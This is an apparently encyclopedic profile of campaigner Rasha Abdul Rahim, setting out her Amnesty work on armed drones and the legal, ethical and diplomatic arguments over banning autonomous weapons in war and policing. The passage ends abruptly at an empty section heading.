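# Rasha Abdul Rahim on Autonomous Weapons, Policing and Technology Companies

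## Career at Amnesty and the arms control background

Rasha Abdul Rahim (also spelled Abdul-Rahim) is a Palestinian human rights campaigner who works on weapons and technology. She made her career at Amnesty International, first in arms control and then at Amnesty Tech, its technology and human rights programme, which she later directed. Until August 2025 she ran People vs Big Tech, a coalition that campaigns against the power of the largest internet companies. Much of her public argument is about autonomous weapons and the treaty she and other campaigners want against them.

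Abdul Rahim studied languages and then got a job at Amnesty while still working on a master's in international relations, she recalls in *Rasha Abdul Rahim*, a question-and-answer profile by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. Her degrees are from Cambridge and the School of Oriental and African Studies in London, according to *Rasha Abdul Rahim*, a biography on the site of the Forum on the Arms Trade, a network of arms experts. *Rasha Abdul-Rahim*, an author page on the site of GISWatch, a survey of the information society, also lists a graduate diploma in law.

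She worked in many Amnesty teams before settling in the arms control team. Amnesty International's *UN* (2017), an October press release on armed drones, lists her as Arms Control Campaigner. Six months later, Amnesty International's *Trump threat puts European role in lethal US drone strikes* (2018) lists her as Researcher on Arms Control, Security Trade and Human Rights.

### Autonomous weapons and the two bodies of law

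Abdul Rahim uses "autonomous weapons system" to mean a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without meaningful human control. Campaigners call these weapons "killer robots". The armed drones of the 2000s and 2010s do not fit the definition, because a pilot steers them over a satellite link, sometimes from thousands of miles away. The British NGO Article 36 coined the term "meaningful human control", which means that a person must make a real decision about each use of force and not merely press a button. The word "meaningful" is the difficult part, because a person can be in the chain of command without deciding anything.

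States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty on especially harmful weapons. Since 2017 the talks have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts, which, despite its name, consists of state delegates. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs formerly called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wants a treaty on these weapons.

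Abdul Rahim dates Amnesty's membership of the coalition to 2013, when she began to look closely at autonomous weapons. Some press coverage from 2018 suggests a later date. Computer Weekly's *Amnesty International backs campaign to ban killer robots* presents the backing as news. Her date is probably right, since she was on the staff and worked on the subject, and the 2018 stories may reflect only a new publicity push. She later joined the coalition's steering committee.

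Two bodies of law govern the use of force, and the case against autonomous weapons looks different under each. Amnesty International's *Key Principles on the Use and Transfer of Armed Drones* (2017) explains both. International human rights law applies at all times, and outside war the state may kill only under that law's standards for law enforcement. Officers may intentionally use lethal force only when they cannot otherwise protect life. For each killing, the state must show that neither capture nor some less harmful means was possible, and that the force was proportionate to the threat.

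International humanitarian law, the law of war, applies alongside human rights law once violence amounts to an armed conflict, which excludes riots and sporadic attacks. Fighting between a government and an armed group qualifies only if it is protracted and reaches a minimum intensity, and if the group has some degree of organisation. Soldiers may then attack enemy fighters, and may attack civilians only while they take a direct part in the hostilities. When in doubt, soldiers must presume that a person is protected. They must call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage, and they must take all feasible precautions to limit that harm.

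Soldiers in an armed conflict may bomb a fighter asleep in a house, provided that the expected harm to the neighbours is not excessive. Police who did the same would be carrying out an extrajudicial execution, because he threatened nobody at that moment and they could have tried to arrest him. "Proportionate" means something different in each body of law, with police weighing force against the danger the suspect poses and soldiers weighing harm to bystanders against military gain.

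### The Arms Trade Treaty and what she took from it

The earliest campaign in Abdul Rahim's published record was for the Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in April 2013 and which entered into force in December 2014. The treaty covers the international trade in conventional arms, from tanks and warships to rifles, but does not ban any weapon. States may not approve a transfer if they know the arms would be used in genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For other exports, they must first assess the risk of serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, and refuse permission if that risk is overriding. They must also keep records of their exports and report on the trade each year.

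The Forum on the Arms Trade describes her as "centrally involved" in the global campaign for the treaty. People usually supply such biographies themselves, so the phrase is probably her own assessment or Amnesty's. The Future of Life Institute profile simply lists the treaty campaign among several things she worked on.

These years convinced her that campaigning takes patience. She told the Future of Life Institute that progress is often frustratingly slow, because campaigners are up against "gargantuan economic and political forces". In her experience, though, campaigns win when people find a potent idea, stay with it for as long as it takes and develop it until political leaders take an interest. She expects a ban on autonomous weapons to be won the same way. The Arms Trade Treaty partly supports her view, because it shows that states will sometimes accept limits on a trade they profit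 from. But it left them free to keep selling arms, whereas the treaty she now wants would require armed forces to give up a class of weapon altogether, which is a good deal more to ask.

### Rules for armed drones

Amnesty launched its drone principles at the UN General Assembly in October 2017. The Forum on the Arms Trade lists Abdul Rahim as a contributor, and she spoke for Amnesty at the launch. She said the use of drones had created a situation in which "the whole world can be treated as a battlefield".

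In eight principles, Amnesty asks states to obey international law when they use drones, be open about their operations, answer for any help they give to another state's strikes, and set up their own oversight. It also asks them to investigate suspected unlawful killings, control the transfer of armed drones, and work towards regional and international standards with civil society taking part. To be open about its operations, a state should acknowledge every strike, explain its legal basis, and publish the names and ages of the dead and the criteria it used to class each of them as a civilian or a combatant.

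Amnesty International states in the same document that it does not oppose armed drones as such. It does want states to prohibit autonomous weapons, and the reason for the distinction is presumably that a drone has a human operator who can be held legally accountable for their decisions.

One drone practice, though, the "signature" strike, raises an issue close to the later debate on autonomous weapons. Operators attack people without knowing who they are, because their movements fit a pattern that someone has judged suspicious. Amnesty objects that this may strip people of the presumption that they are civilians. The same objection would apply to a machine that picked its targets by pattern, without an operator who could doubt the choice.

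### *Deadly Assistance*

In April 2018 Amnesty International published *Deadly Assistance*, a study of what the UK, Germany, the Netherlands and Italy contributed to the US drone programme. It appeared under Amnesty's own name, but Abdul Rahim was probably the main author, because the Forum on the Arms Trade lists it among her publications without the word "contributor" that it attaches to the drone principles. She was certainly its public spokesperson. Amnesty quoted her at length in its press release, and Amnesty International UK announced in *Drones* that she would present the findings at a parliamentary event in the House of Lords on 23 April.

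Amnesty's research was desk-based and relied on parliamentary debates and committee reports, court cases, journalists' investigations, and US National Security Agency documents released by the whistleblower Edward Snowden. Amnesty also spoke to NGOs that follow the subject, including Drone Wars UK and the Dutch organisation PAX. For the strikes themselves, it drew on its own 2013 report on Pakistan, for which it had reviewed 45 strikes and investigated nine in detail. One of the nine strikes killed Mamana Bibi, a 68-year-old woman, as she picked vegetables near her grandchildren.

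The four governments helped in different ways:

- **UK:** RAF Croughton, a base in Northamptonshire, has a direct communications link to the US base in Djibouti from which most strikes on Yemen and Somalia take off. British pilots have also served in a US Air Force wing that flies drones from Nevada.
- **Germany:** Ramstein Air Base passes data from drones on to ground stations in the United States. A system with the codename GILGAMESH turns a device under the drone into a fake mobile phone receiver, and the target's phone connects to it and gives away its position.
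- **Netherlands:** The government admitted that it had given the United States 1.8 million records of telephone metadata, meaning details such as the time and place of a call. According to press reports, US forces used Dutch data to target suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab in Somalia.
- **Italy:** In January 2016 the government allowed the United States to launch armed drones from Sigonella in Sicily, at first only for "defensive" strikes to protect special forces in Libya.

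Amnesty's legal argument starts from Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. A state shares responsibility for another state's wrongful act if it helps while knowing the circumstances, and if the act would also have been wrongful had the helper committed it. Amnesty reads "knowing" broadly, to include near certainty and wilful blindness to credible public evidence, and does not require the helper to want the unlawful result. On that reading, European governments can hardly plead ignorance after more than a decade of published reports on unlawful US strikes. A government could reply that general reports about a programme are not knowledge of a particular strike, but the programme's secrecy makes that reply hard to test.

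The evidence is weaker for individual strikes. In *European assistance to deadly US drone strikes* (2018), a short public guide to the study, Amnesty International conceded that it could not make explicit links between European help and specific attacks. *Deadly Assistance* contains one near exception. Leaked British documents showed that a surveillance programme at RAF Menwith Hill had facilitated a strike in Yemen in March 2012 on two men described in the documents as members of al-Qa'ida in the Arabian Peninsula. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which counts casualties from drone strikes, reported that the attack also killed a 60-year-old man who was walking nearby and wounded six children. That ties British help to a civilian death, though it does not settle whether the strike was unlawful. On Italy, Amnesty said it could not definitively conclude that the government was responsible.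 For all four countries, Amnesty claims only a risk, and its case for that is persuasive.

Abdul Rahim questioned the quality of the intelligence. She said in the press release that the US government described the killings as "targeted" when the evidence suggested otherwise. The release cited leaked Pentagon papers on a special operations campaign in Afghanistan. According to the papers, 90 per cent of the people killed by drone strikes over five months of 2013 were not the intended targets. The figure covers only that campaign, and the unintended victims were not necessarily civilians.

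Amnesty sent its findings to all four governments before publication. The Netherlands replied in time for the study and Germany in time for the press release, but the UK and Italy had not replied by then. The Netherlands said that it does not cooperate with unlawful targeted killings and that its defence minister had adopted new safeguards on sharing intelligence. It also confirmed that it had no specific policy on assistance to US lethal operations. Germany said that it could discuss intelligence matters only with parliamentary committees that meet in secret, and that pending court cases prevented it from answering some questions.

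Amnesty wanted public inquiries in each country and binding rules requiring governments to assess the risk before helping, and to suspend their help if there was credible information of a violation. Nineteen NGOs made a similar joint appeal on 25 April in *European Assistance to the US Lethal Drone Programme* (Amnesty International, 2018). Article 36, an ally of Amnesty but one that knows the field, called Amnesty's study the "fullest account to date" of Europe's hidden part in the strikes in its paper *Stealth Bombing*.

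### Amnesty Tech and after

Abdul Rahim next moved to Amnesty Tech, which had developed separately from the arms control work. In *The Journey of Amnesty Tech*, Baker traces the programme to 2012, when Amnesty hired Tanya O'Carroll as its first officer for technology and human rights, just after the Arab Spring had shown what protesters could do with social media. Baker wrote the history for The Engine Room, a non-profit, with Amnesty's support and mostly from interviews with the programme's founders and staff, so it reflects an insider perspective.

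The first project was Panic Button, a phone app that let activists in danger alert trusted contacts. It sent false alarms, and Amnesty eventually retired it, but it got people in the organisation talking about technology. Then in 2013 Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance convinced senior managers that they needed a dedicated team. O'Carroll and two colleagues, Sherif Elsayed-Ali and Danna Ingleton, won support by promising that the work would not add to the budget. Amnesty's German section paid for three posts, and the Ford Foundation became an important funder. It took about a year and a half to secure one and a half posts, and another year to reach three people. A larger research programme followed in 2018, and by mid-2020 the team had 15 staff in seven countries.

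As Deputy Director, Abdul Rahim led the programme's work on AI and big data and continued her work on autonomous weapons. Her Forum on the Arms Trade biography gives her this title and lists a book chapter from November 2019, so she held the post around then or later. In *Digital Rights are Human Rights*, an article for the Digital Freedom Fund, she connected the two subjects, writing that surveillance and the loss of privacy may be feeding the development of autonomous weapons.

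She signed that article as acting Co-Director. The title most likely dates from after the summer of 2020, when, according to Baker, O'Carroll was director and Ingleton was deputy. The exact dates of Abdul Rahim's time as Director are unclear, but it began after that summer and had ended by about March 2025, when *The People vs Genocide*, a newsletter article by People vs Big Tech, called her that coalition's director. Damini Satija, who had joined Amnesty to set up a team investigating the use of algorithms in welfare systems, has since led the programme as interim director, probably as Abdul Rahim's successor. *Damini Satija*, an author page on the American Civil Liberties Union's website, puts the programme's staff at 30, twice the number in 2020.

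People vs Big Tech is a coalition of more than 150 organisations, according to *Ava Lee (moderator)*, a speaker page for the CPDP conference. In *Combat-Tested on the Palestine’ Population Technology Bargain* (2025), an interview with Simona Levi for the digital rights group Xnet, Abdul Rahim said she had worked there to hold technology companies to account through the EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act. The first sets duties for online platforms on illegal content, systemic risks and transparency, and the second limits how the largest platforms may use their market power. Abdul Rahim left in August 2025, and Ava Lee, who came from the campaign group Global Witness, now leads the coalition. By October Abdul Rahim was working on technology companies' role in the war in Gaza.

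## The legal and ethical case against autonomous weapons in war and policing

Abdul Rahim set out her case against autonomous weapons at length in *The weaponisation of AI*, a chapter in the 2019 edition of GISWatch. Much of it comes from *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), a briefing that Amnesty International launched in Geneva that April. The chapter repeats some sentences almost word for word from the briefing, which has no named author. Abdul Rahim may have written both, or she could equally have drawn on a colleague's work.

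The chapter covers both war and policing, but the briefing is mostly about policing because other groups had already written about war. Some of their premises concern what machines can do, and these may no longer be true, since the two texts were published in 2015 and 2019. The premises about dignity and responsibility would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

### Choosing targets in war

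Abdul Rahim argues that autonomous weapons could not comply with the law of war, because telling fighters from civilians and judging proportionality depend on context, in crowded, fast-changing places. She relies on Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who wrote in 2013 that such decisions take common sense, a grasp of people's intentions and perhaps compassion. Heyns said that humans might have these qualities and robots "definitely do not".

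This argument is more convincing for some targets than for others. A warship looks the same whatever its crew intends, but a man with a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer guarding his goats or a soldier about to surrender, depending on his intentions. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) adds that fighters in modern wars often wear no uniform, and that armies already use software to help find targets from phone data, which cannot show for certain who is carrying the phone. Proportionality is harder still, because there is no agreed way to weigh civilian deaths against the destruction of a bridge, and so there are no correct answers from which a machine could learn. Human commanders have no such answers either, but the law leaves the decision to their judgement.

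In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Ronald Arkin objects that autonomous weapons should be compared with real soldiers, who kill civilians out of fear, anger, revenge and inexperience. Arkin is a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and the US Army helped to fund his research. He argues that a robot has no life to protect, so it could hold its fire until the target was confirmed. It could also have better sensors than a soldier, combine more information, and report crimes committed by the soldiers beside it. It need not distort new evidence to fit a first impression, an error that may have led the crew of the USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

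Arkin did not think such machines would be ready soon. His laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation, and recognising people who were out of the fight was still an unsolved problem. Arkin (2015) confined the proposal to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter, in wars between states where few civilians would be present. Soldiers would fight alongside the machines and be able to override them. Arkin (2020), in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, still wanted a moratorium until the weapons proved safe, and a ban if they could not reduce civilian harm. His position is closer to Amnesty's than it sounds, because both supported Heyns's call for a moratorium, although for Amnesty it was a fallback in case states refused a ban.

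Abdul Rahim answers this argument in her chapter without naming Arkin. She calls the choice between emotional humans and accurate machines a "false dichotomy", because algorithms reflect human biases and neither humans nor machines are infallible. She adds that empathy can lead to acts of mercy. But Arkin claimed only that robots could break the law less often than soldiers do, not that they would be infallible, and settling that question would require comparing error rates.

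Her better answer is that armies should combine human judgement with the speed and endurance of machines. This would keep most of the advantages Arkin describes. Like an autonomous weapon, a remotely piloted drone has nobody on board to protect, and it can carry the same sensors. The army does give up speed, so the argument for full autonomy is strongest where a person would be too slow, as in shooting down incoming missiles.

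### An armed drone and a protester

Arkin's limits leave out policing, where almost everyone the machine encounters is a civilian. Abdul Rahim lists five conditions that police must all meet when using potentially lethal force. The force must have a sufficient basis in law, be necessary to protect life, be a last resort and be proportionate to the threat, and officers must be held accountable for it afterwards.

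The details come from the UN Basic Principles, standards on police use of force that a UN congress adopted in 1990. They are not a treaty, but Amnesty holds that the substance of Principle 9, on firearms, is binding law. Under Principle 9, police may fire at someone only if milder means would fail, and only to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent an especially serious crime that threatens life, or to arrest or prevent the escape of someone who poses such a danger. They may shoot to kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Abdul Rahim merges the two thresholds into one rule about imminent threats, which understates how strict the principle is on intentional killing.

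Suppose a police drone with a gun is flying over a demonstration, and its software detects a man holding something long and dark. The drone can shoot him without an officer's approval.

Legislators can settle the legal basis in advance. The first difficulty is judging whether someone poses a threat to life. The software must identify what the person is holding, and Human Rights Watch warns that it could mistake a shiny cane for a gun. Better cameras and training data may reduce such errors. But correctly identifying a gun would not be enough to establish a threat, because the person may have just taken it from somebody else. An officer would judge the person's intentions from their face, their voice and what happened a minute earlier, and might also get them wrong.

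Before shooting, the police must try whatever else might work, including talking and waiting. The drone could broadcast a warning, but the man may be deaf or may not know how to surrender to a machine. The drone has the advantage that Arkin described. Nobody dies if the man shoots at it, so it can wait longer than an officer could, but the people near him are still in danger.

For the force to be proportionate, the drone must use the least harmful means that would stop him, and break off if he drops the object. Software can track an object well enough, but a person is needed to decide how much risk to the crowd is acceptable to stop a threat that may not exist, because that means deciding how much each person's safety counts. Accountability also requires a person, because although the drone's log might be more reliable than an officer's memory, investigators would have nobody whose reasons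 they could examine.

Assessing a threat, deciding whether force is the last resort and keeping the response proportionate all require judgement about people, which Amnesty thought machines could not exercise. According to the 2015 briefing, nobody could program a robot to persuade, negotiate and de-escalate in line with international standards. AI systems in 2026 can interpret photographs, hold long conversations and discuss a stranger's likely motives, often well, so this is no longer clearly impossible. But their skill in a chat window is poor evidence that they could do it from a drone, over a noisy crowd and within seconds.

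Human Rights Watch cites a test of a model that would have used force against someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. With more data, the model made the same mistake with higher confidence. One test does not show that every system would fail. But Amnesty put the burden of proof on the states that want these weapons, and it belongs there because mistakes can kill people.

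Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General, argues that police must keep reassessing a situation, which a machine with fixed instructions cannot do. A machine that adapted to subtle changes in people's behaviour might manage it, but it would then be unpredictable and so outside meaningful human control. This argument depends less on what machines are unable to do, so it can still hold as AI improves. On its own, however, it would also rule out armed police officers, who are adaptable and hard to predict too. The law still lets officers carry guns, and the important difference is that a court can punish an officer but not a machine.

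### Less-lethal weapons and protests

Amnesty wanted a ban to cover less-lethal weapons as well, because tear gas, rubber bullets and electric-shock darts can kill. Under Principle 4 of the UN Basic Principles, police must try non-violent means before using any force. If force is unavoidable, they must choose the means likely to cause the least harm, and they must get medical help to the injured.

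Diplomats in Geneva were discussing "lethal" weapons under the CCW, which applies only in armed conflict, so any rules they agreed might not cover a robot that fired tear gas at demonstrators. Some states thought existing weapons reviews would be enough, since a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether new weapons are lawful. Amnesty replied that few countries had formal procedures for this and that the duty covers only warfare. Police may sometimes even use weapons that are banned in war, such as tear gas.

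Abdul Rahim also fears that autonomous weapons would threaten the right to protest. She quotes Heyns's remark that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, and a ruler with obedient machines would not face that risk. Machines could be designed to refuse some orders, as chatbots already refuse some requests, but a government that wanted to crush protests would presumably buy machines that obey. Human Rights Watch adds that the existence of such weapons could be enough to deter people from protesting.

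In 2015, Amnesty listed existing robotic weapons to show where the technology was heading, relying largely on manufacturers' websites and brochures. The Spanish RiotBot could carry launchers for pepper balls, and the Israeli Guardium, an unmanned ground vehicle, could patrol a border by itself while people operated its weapons remotely. The American ShadowHawk drone could carry a shotgun or grenade launchers. A sheriff's office in Texas unveiled one in 2011, initially for surveillance. Amnesty cites the ShadowHawk's "fully autonomous function" as a warning sign, but the phrase describes the drone's avionics and probably means an autopilot, not a system that selects targets.

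Abdul Rahim's chapter also discusses the drones that Israel used to fire tear gas at protesters in Gaza in 2018. She calls them semi-autonomous but doesn't explain which functions were automated. She predicts that police will use more autonomous systems in future.

American police and manufacturers have since moved towards arming drones, with some retreats. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, described several cases in June 2026. Axon, which makes Tasers, paused work on a Taser drone for schools after a public backlash. Campus Guardian Angel, another company, planned to test drones in schools in Georgia and Florida that autumn that would crash into gunmen or spray them with irritants. In 2022, San Francisco banned its police from using robots for deadly force. EFF considers the ban too narrow because it wants cities to prohibit less-lethal force too, and to cover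 drones as well as robots.

404 Media reported in *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* that the city's police drone rules changed twice in ten days. The manual had forbidden weapons since 2024, but a version dated 21 June 2026 allowed them with the police superintendent's written approval. Local activists noticed and began calling council members, and a version dated 1 July restored the ban. The police said the June text was only a draft. Federal aviation rules already prohibit drones from carrying dangerous weapons. Skydio, which supplies the city's drones, had promised in 2020 not to arm its products, but in June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said it was not the company's place to tell the military what to do with them.

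Police in Albania went further in late November 2026 and dropped tear gas from drones on demonstrators in the capital, Tirana, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Jo vetëm nga toka, policia hedh gaz lotsjellës edhe me dron* (2026). The country's ombudsman told the police to keep their footage and say who had ordered the tear gas drops, as the drone news site DroneXL reported in *NOPD Drones Took 240 Calls in a Month* (2026).

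None of these reports describes a weapon that picks its own targets. Amnesty wrote in 2015 that full autonomy was only a matter of time, but there is still little sign of it in police weapons. Resistance to arming police drones at all seems to be weakening, which would remove one obstacle to fully autonomous police weapons.

### Dignity

Abdul Rahim would object even to a machine that met every legal condition. She quotes Heyns's report of a widespread concern that letting autonomous weapons kill people "may denigrate the value of life itself", and argues that it would undermine the right to a life with dignity. Her legal support for this is thin, because she cites Article 10 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects people in detention, not people on a street or a battlefield. In 2024 Amnesty relied instead on the covenant's general recognition of human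 dignity and on the UN code of conduct for police, which requires officers to respect and protect that dignity.

Human Rights Watch argues that whether a killing respects dignity depends on how the decision was made as well as on the result. It says a machine does not understand what a life is worth, feels no compassion, and reduces the person to data points. An artillery shell feels no compassion either, but the gunner, who may never see the victims, chose to fire at that place and has to live with the deaths. No human being decides to kill the particular man whom an autonomous weapon selects. The difference is smaller if a commander knowingly sends the weapon into an area full of enemy soldiers.

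In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow accepts more of Arkin's case than most critics do. He thinks the ethical argument for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than they have acknowledged, but still finds such targeting unethical for reasons that do not depend on its consequences. If Arkin is right that the machines would spare civilians, refusing to use them on those grounds would lead to more civilian deaths, and Amnesty does not say how many deaths it would accept.

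The drawback is less obvious in policing, because Arkin's evidence is all about war. Amnesty also expects police forces to send the machines into poor neighbourhoods where people already distrust the police, which could make confrontations more violent.

### Unpredictability and arms races

Abdul Rahim argues that autonomous weapons are a security risk because they are open to hacking, deception and design errors, and because engineers cannot predict how a complex system will respond to every situation. The behavior of two such systems facing each other would be even harder to predict. She also expects an arms race, the spread of the software to armed groups, and unintended escalation of conflicts. Piloted drones can also be hacked and spread to new users. The danger more specific to autonomy is that two systems could react to each other before anyone had time to intervene.

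Her forecast of an arms race has proved fairly accurate. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls the military adoption of AI a global phenomenon, though military AI includes much besides autonomous weapons. In January 2026 a Pentagon memo called for faster adoption in pursuit of "Military AI Dominance". According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the memo apparently also removed a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The AI company Anthropic said it drew a red line at fully autonomous weapons. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk".

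Arkin doubted that anyone could enforce a ban, and noted that a pope banned the crossbow in 1139. He took comfort in a 2012 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which he thought came close to a moratorium. Judging by the 2026 memo, a government can easily loosen limits it has imposed on itself, which is a good reason to want a treaty, even an imperfect one.

### The accountability gap

Abdul Rahim argues that if an autonomous weapon killed someone unlawfully, there might be no one to blame. In Tirana, by contrast, a person ordered the tear gas, whether or not the police say who. She argues that a court cannot punish a machine, and that programmers, manufacturers, commanders and politicians could not reasonably foresee what it would do in every situation it might meet. Without meaningful control, a commander could not stop it either. She concludes that states could not fulfil their duty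 to investigate unlawful killings and provide a remedy.

Arkin sees no gap in responsibility because a robot is not a moral agent. He treats it like any other weapon and holds that a human must always be responsible for its use. A related answer is that the doctrine of command responsibility already covers autonomous weapons. It makes commanders liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Principle 24 of the UN Basic Principles applies a similar rule to senior police officers.

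Human Rights Watch argues that the doctrine of command responsibility does not suit autonomous weapons. A commander who cannot predict what the machine will do lacks the knowledge the doctrine requires and cannot prevent the act, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Suing the manufacturer would rarely help in the United States, where defence contractors have broad immunity.

That reply only partly succeeds. If nobody can foresee what a weapon will do among civilians, sending it there is reckless, and a court could hold the commander responsible. The harder case is a weapon that works correctly a thousand times and then kills a child. The commander had good reason to trust it and nobody intended the death, so there may be no crime to prosecute. There may also be no crime when an ordinary missile malfunctions, but an autonomous weapon would have selected the child as its target.

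Abdul Rahim also conflates punishment with compensation. A state can owe reparations to a family even if no individual is guilty, so her claim that victims could not receive full reparation is too strong. Human control does not guarantee justice. Amnesty pointed out in 2015 that the United States had not investigated the drone killings Amnesty had documented in Pakistan, although people had ordered and carried out every strike. It argued that autonomy would add another layer of distance and make accountability "impossible". By 2024 it was saying, more cautiously, that these weapons "could create" an accountability vacuum.

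### What Amnesty changed by 2024

In 2015, Amnesty defined autonomous weapons as weapons that attack without meaningful human control "that can ensure the lawful use of force". This definition assumes part of the conclusion, because a weapon without the control needed for lawful use is bound to look unlawful. The 2024 definition is neutral and covers any weapon that detects a target and applies force to it based on sensor readings, without an immediate human command.

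The new definition also covers systems that Amnesty does not want to abolish, so Amnesty had to change its demand. In 2015 it called for a ban on all autonomous weapons, and Abdul Rahim repeated the call in 2019. In its 2024 submission, Amnesty asked for a treaty that would ban weapons that cannot be used with meaningful human control or that are designed to target people, and would regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch proposed much the same in 2025. The two organisations belong to the same campaign, so their agreement shows a common policy and does not independently confirm the argument.

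Little would change for the police, because they use weapons almost exclusively against people. A ban on weapons that target people would therefore rule out autonomous ones in policing altogether, without anyone having to prove what machines can or cannot understand. But the treaty would have to apply outside armed conflict, which the CCW does not.

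## Statements at the Geneva weapons talks and what states did

Amnesty International (2014) raised policing at the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, in Geneva in May 2014. It called for a ban on the weapons in war and outside it, including less-lethal ones, and asked delegates to examine whether the CCW could deal with policing at all. It urged governments that would not support a ban to at least observe a moratorium, and every government to work out a national policy. It also wanted a formal Group of Governmental Experts to replace the informal meetings, with more time and a view to negotiations. The published statement does not name the speaker.

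Two weeks later, Amnesty International (2014) made the same demands in a written statement to the UN Human Rights Council, a more natural place to discuss the police. Amnesty added that a state wanting such a weapon should first show "beyond reasonable doubt" that specific uses of it would be lawful. That is the standard for a criminal conviction, and few weapons of any kind would meet it before being used.

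In November 2014 the CCW states agreed only to hold another five-day informal meeting.

### The April 2015 talks

Abdul Rahim went to Geneva for that second meeting. Wareham (2015) reports in *Report on Activities* that 50 campaigners and delegates from 90 countries took part. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so her report is a campaigner's record, though she compiled it from posted statements and notes of the debates. Amnesty spoke in the session on international law and asked states to consider the right to life, human dignity and policing. Wareham doesn't name Amnesty's speaker, who could well have been Abdul Rahim.

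The words that are certainly Abdul Rahim's come from the Amnesty International press release *Ban killer robots before their use in policing puts lives at risk*. She said that people were still overlooking the likelihood that police would use autonomous weapons, and that it was "very difficult to imagine" a machine replacing human judgement about potentially lethal force. Amnesty asked for a pre-emptive ban on developing, stockpiling, transferring, deploying and using the weapons. A ban on use alone would have let states build and stockpile them.

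Her complaint about policing was fair. Several speakers raised the subject that week, but their statements did not change the scope of the CCW. Heyns urged states to consider uses outside armed conflict and asked whether the word "lethal" was necessary. Palestine expected more civilian than military use, and Ireland wanted human rights bodies to address the issue too. The U.S. Delegation accepted in its statement of 16 April that human rights law and national law would play "a vital role" in any discussion of law enforcement, border control or crowd control.

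### Why states resisted a ban

At least eight states supported a ban by the end of the week. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan had already done so, and Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine joined them. None of the eight was a leading developer of robotic weapons. The leading developers had several different objections.

The United States thought it "premature" to say where the talks might lead, after only nine days of discussion over two years. It preferred to speak of human judgement in developing, buying and using weapons, because it found "meaningful human control" ambiguous and open to too narrow a reading. It also saw possible benefits in autonomous weapons, such as sparing soldiers from danger and helping in peacekeeping missions. As an interim step, it proposed a document on how states should review new weapons. Israel asked for "an open mind". It argued that the weapons would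 not make decisions, since they would operate as people had designed them, and that careful use might improve compliance with the law of war. Canada asked about the dignity of those whose lives the weapons could save. The Israeli and Canadian positions were close to Arkin's argument that machines might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

France called meaningful human control "too vague" and said it was too early to tell whether the weapons could comply with the law. India had similar doubts about the concept. Russia agreed that losing control of weapons was unacceptable, but feared that states would judge the weapons by political criteria outside the law of war.

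Greece, though uneasy about letting machines decide over life and death, raised the most difficult question for supporters of a ban. It asked what the legal basis for prohibiting the weapons would be if they could fully comply with the law of war. Greece could think of only the Martens Clause, which protects people under the principles of humanity and the public conscience where no treaty covers their case, and it doubted that this was enough.

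But states can write a new treaty for ethical or political reasons, whatever the existing law says. In 1995 they prohibited blinding laser weapons in a protocol to the CCW, before the weapons were in wide use. Human Rights Watch told the 2015 meeting that military lawyers had called that ban and later ones unnecessary too, and the International Committee of the Red Cross was still citing the laser ban as a precedent in 2026. The precedent is imperfect because a blinding laser is a recognisable device that armies could easily do without, whereas software for choosing targets can go into many kinds of weapon. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who addressed the meeting, thought inspectors could manage this problem by examining a weapon's software and hardware to see whether it allowed meaningful human control.

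### The UK's definition

The UK told the 2015 meeting that lethal autonomous weapons "do not exist and may never exist". It listed ten questions that targeting staff ask to validate a target, and said that answering them would take technology beyond anything even envisaged. The UK said it had no intention of developing such weapons. It said some of its defensive systems could operate automatically, but a person always helped to set the limits for this.

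Ministry of Defence doctrine published in 2017 used a similarly restrictive definition. It called a system "autonomous" only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and classed less capable systems as automated. Abdul Rahim has criticised this definition, which is much narrower than her own. For example, a drone that circles over a road and fires at anything shaped like a lorry, without anyone approving the shot, would not be autonomous under the British definition because it does not understand intent. It would be autonomous under hers, unless the person who set its limits had meaningful control over each attack.

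In 2015 the UK and France said they had no plans to acquire fully autonomous weapons, yet three years later Amnesty listed both among the states already developing autonomous weapons. The UK's definition helps explain how these statements could both be true. A ban on weapons as the UK defined them would have restricted it very little, but it still opposed new law, arguing that the existing law of war could cope with "an evolution in automation".

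Abdul Rahim expected the technology much sooner than the UK did. Before the next round of meetings in 2015, she told Kristian, in *Amnesty International is already pushing to ban killer robots*, that robotic weapons were "only one step away from being autonomous". That step took longer than she implied. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflict zones, but not on a large scale, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. If they are right, her forecast was still more accurate than the UK's.

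### A formal group, but no negotiations

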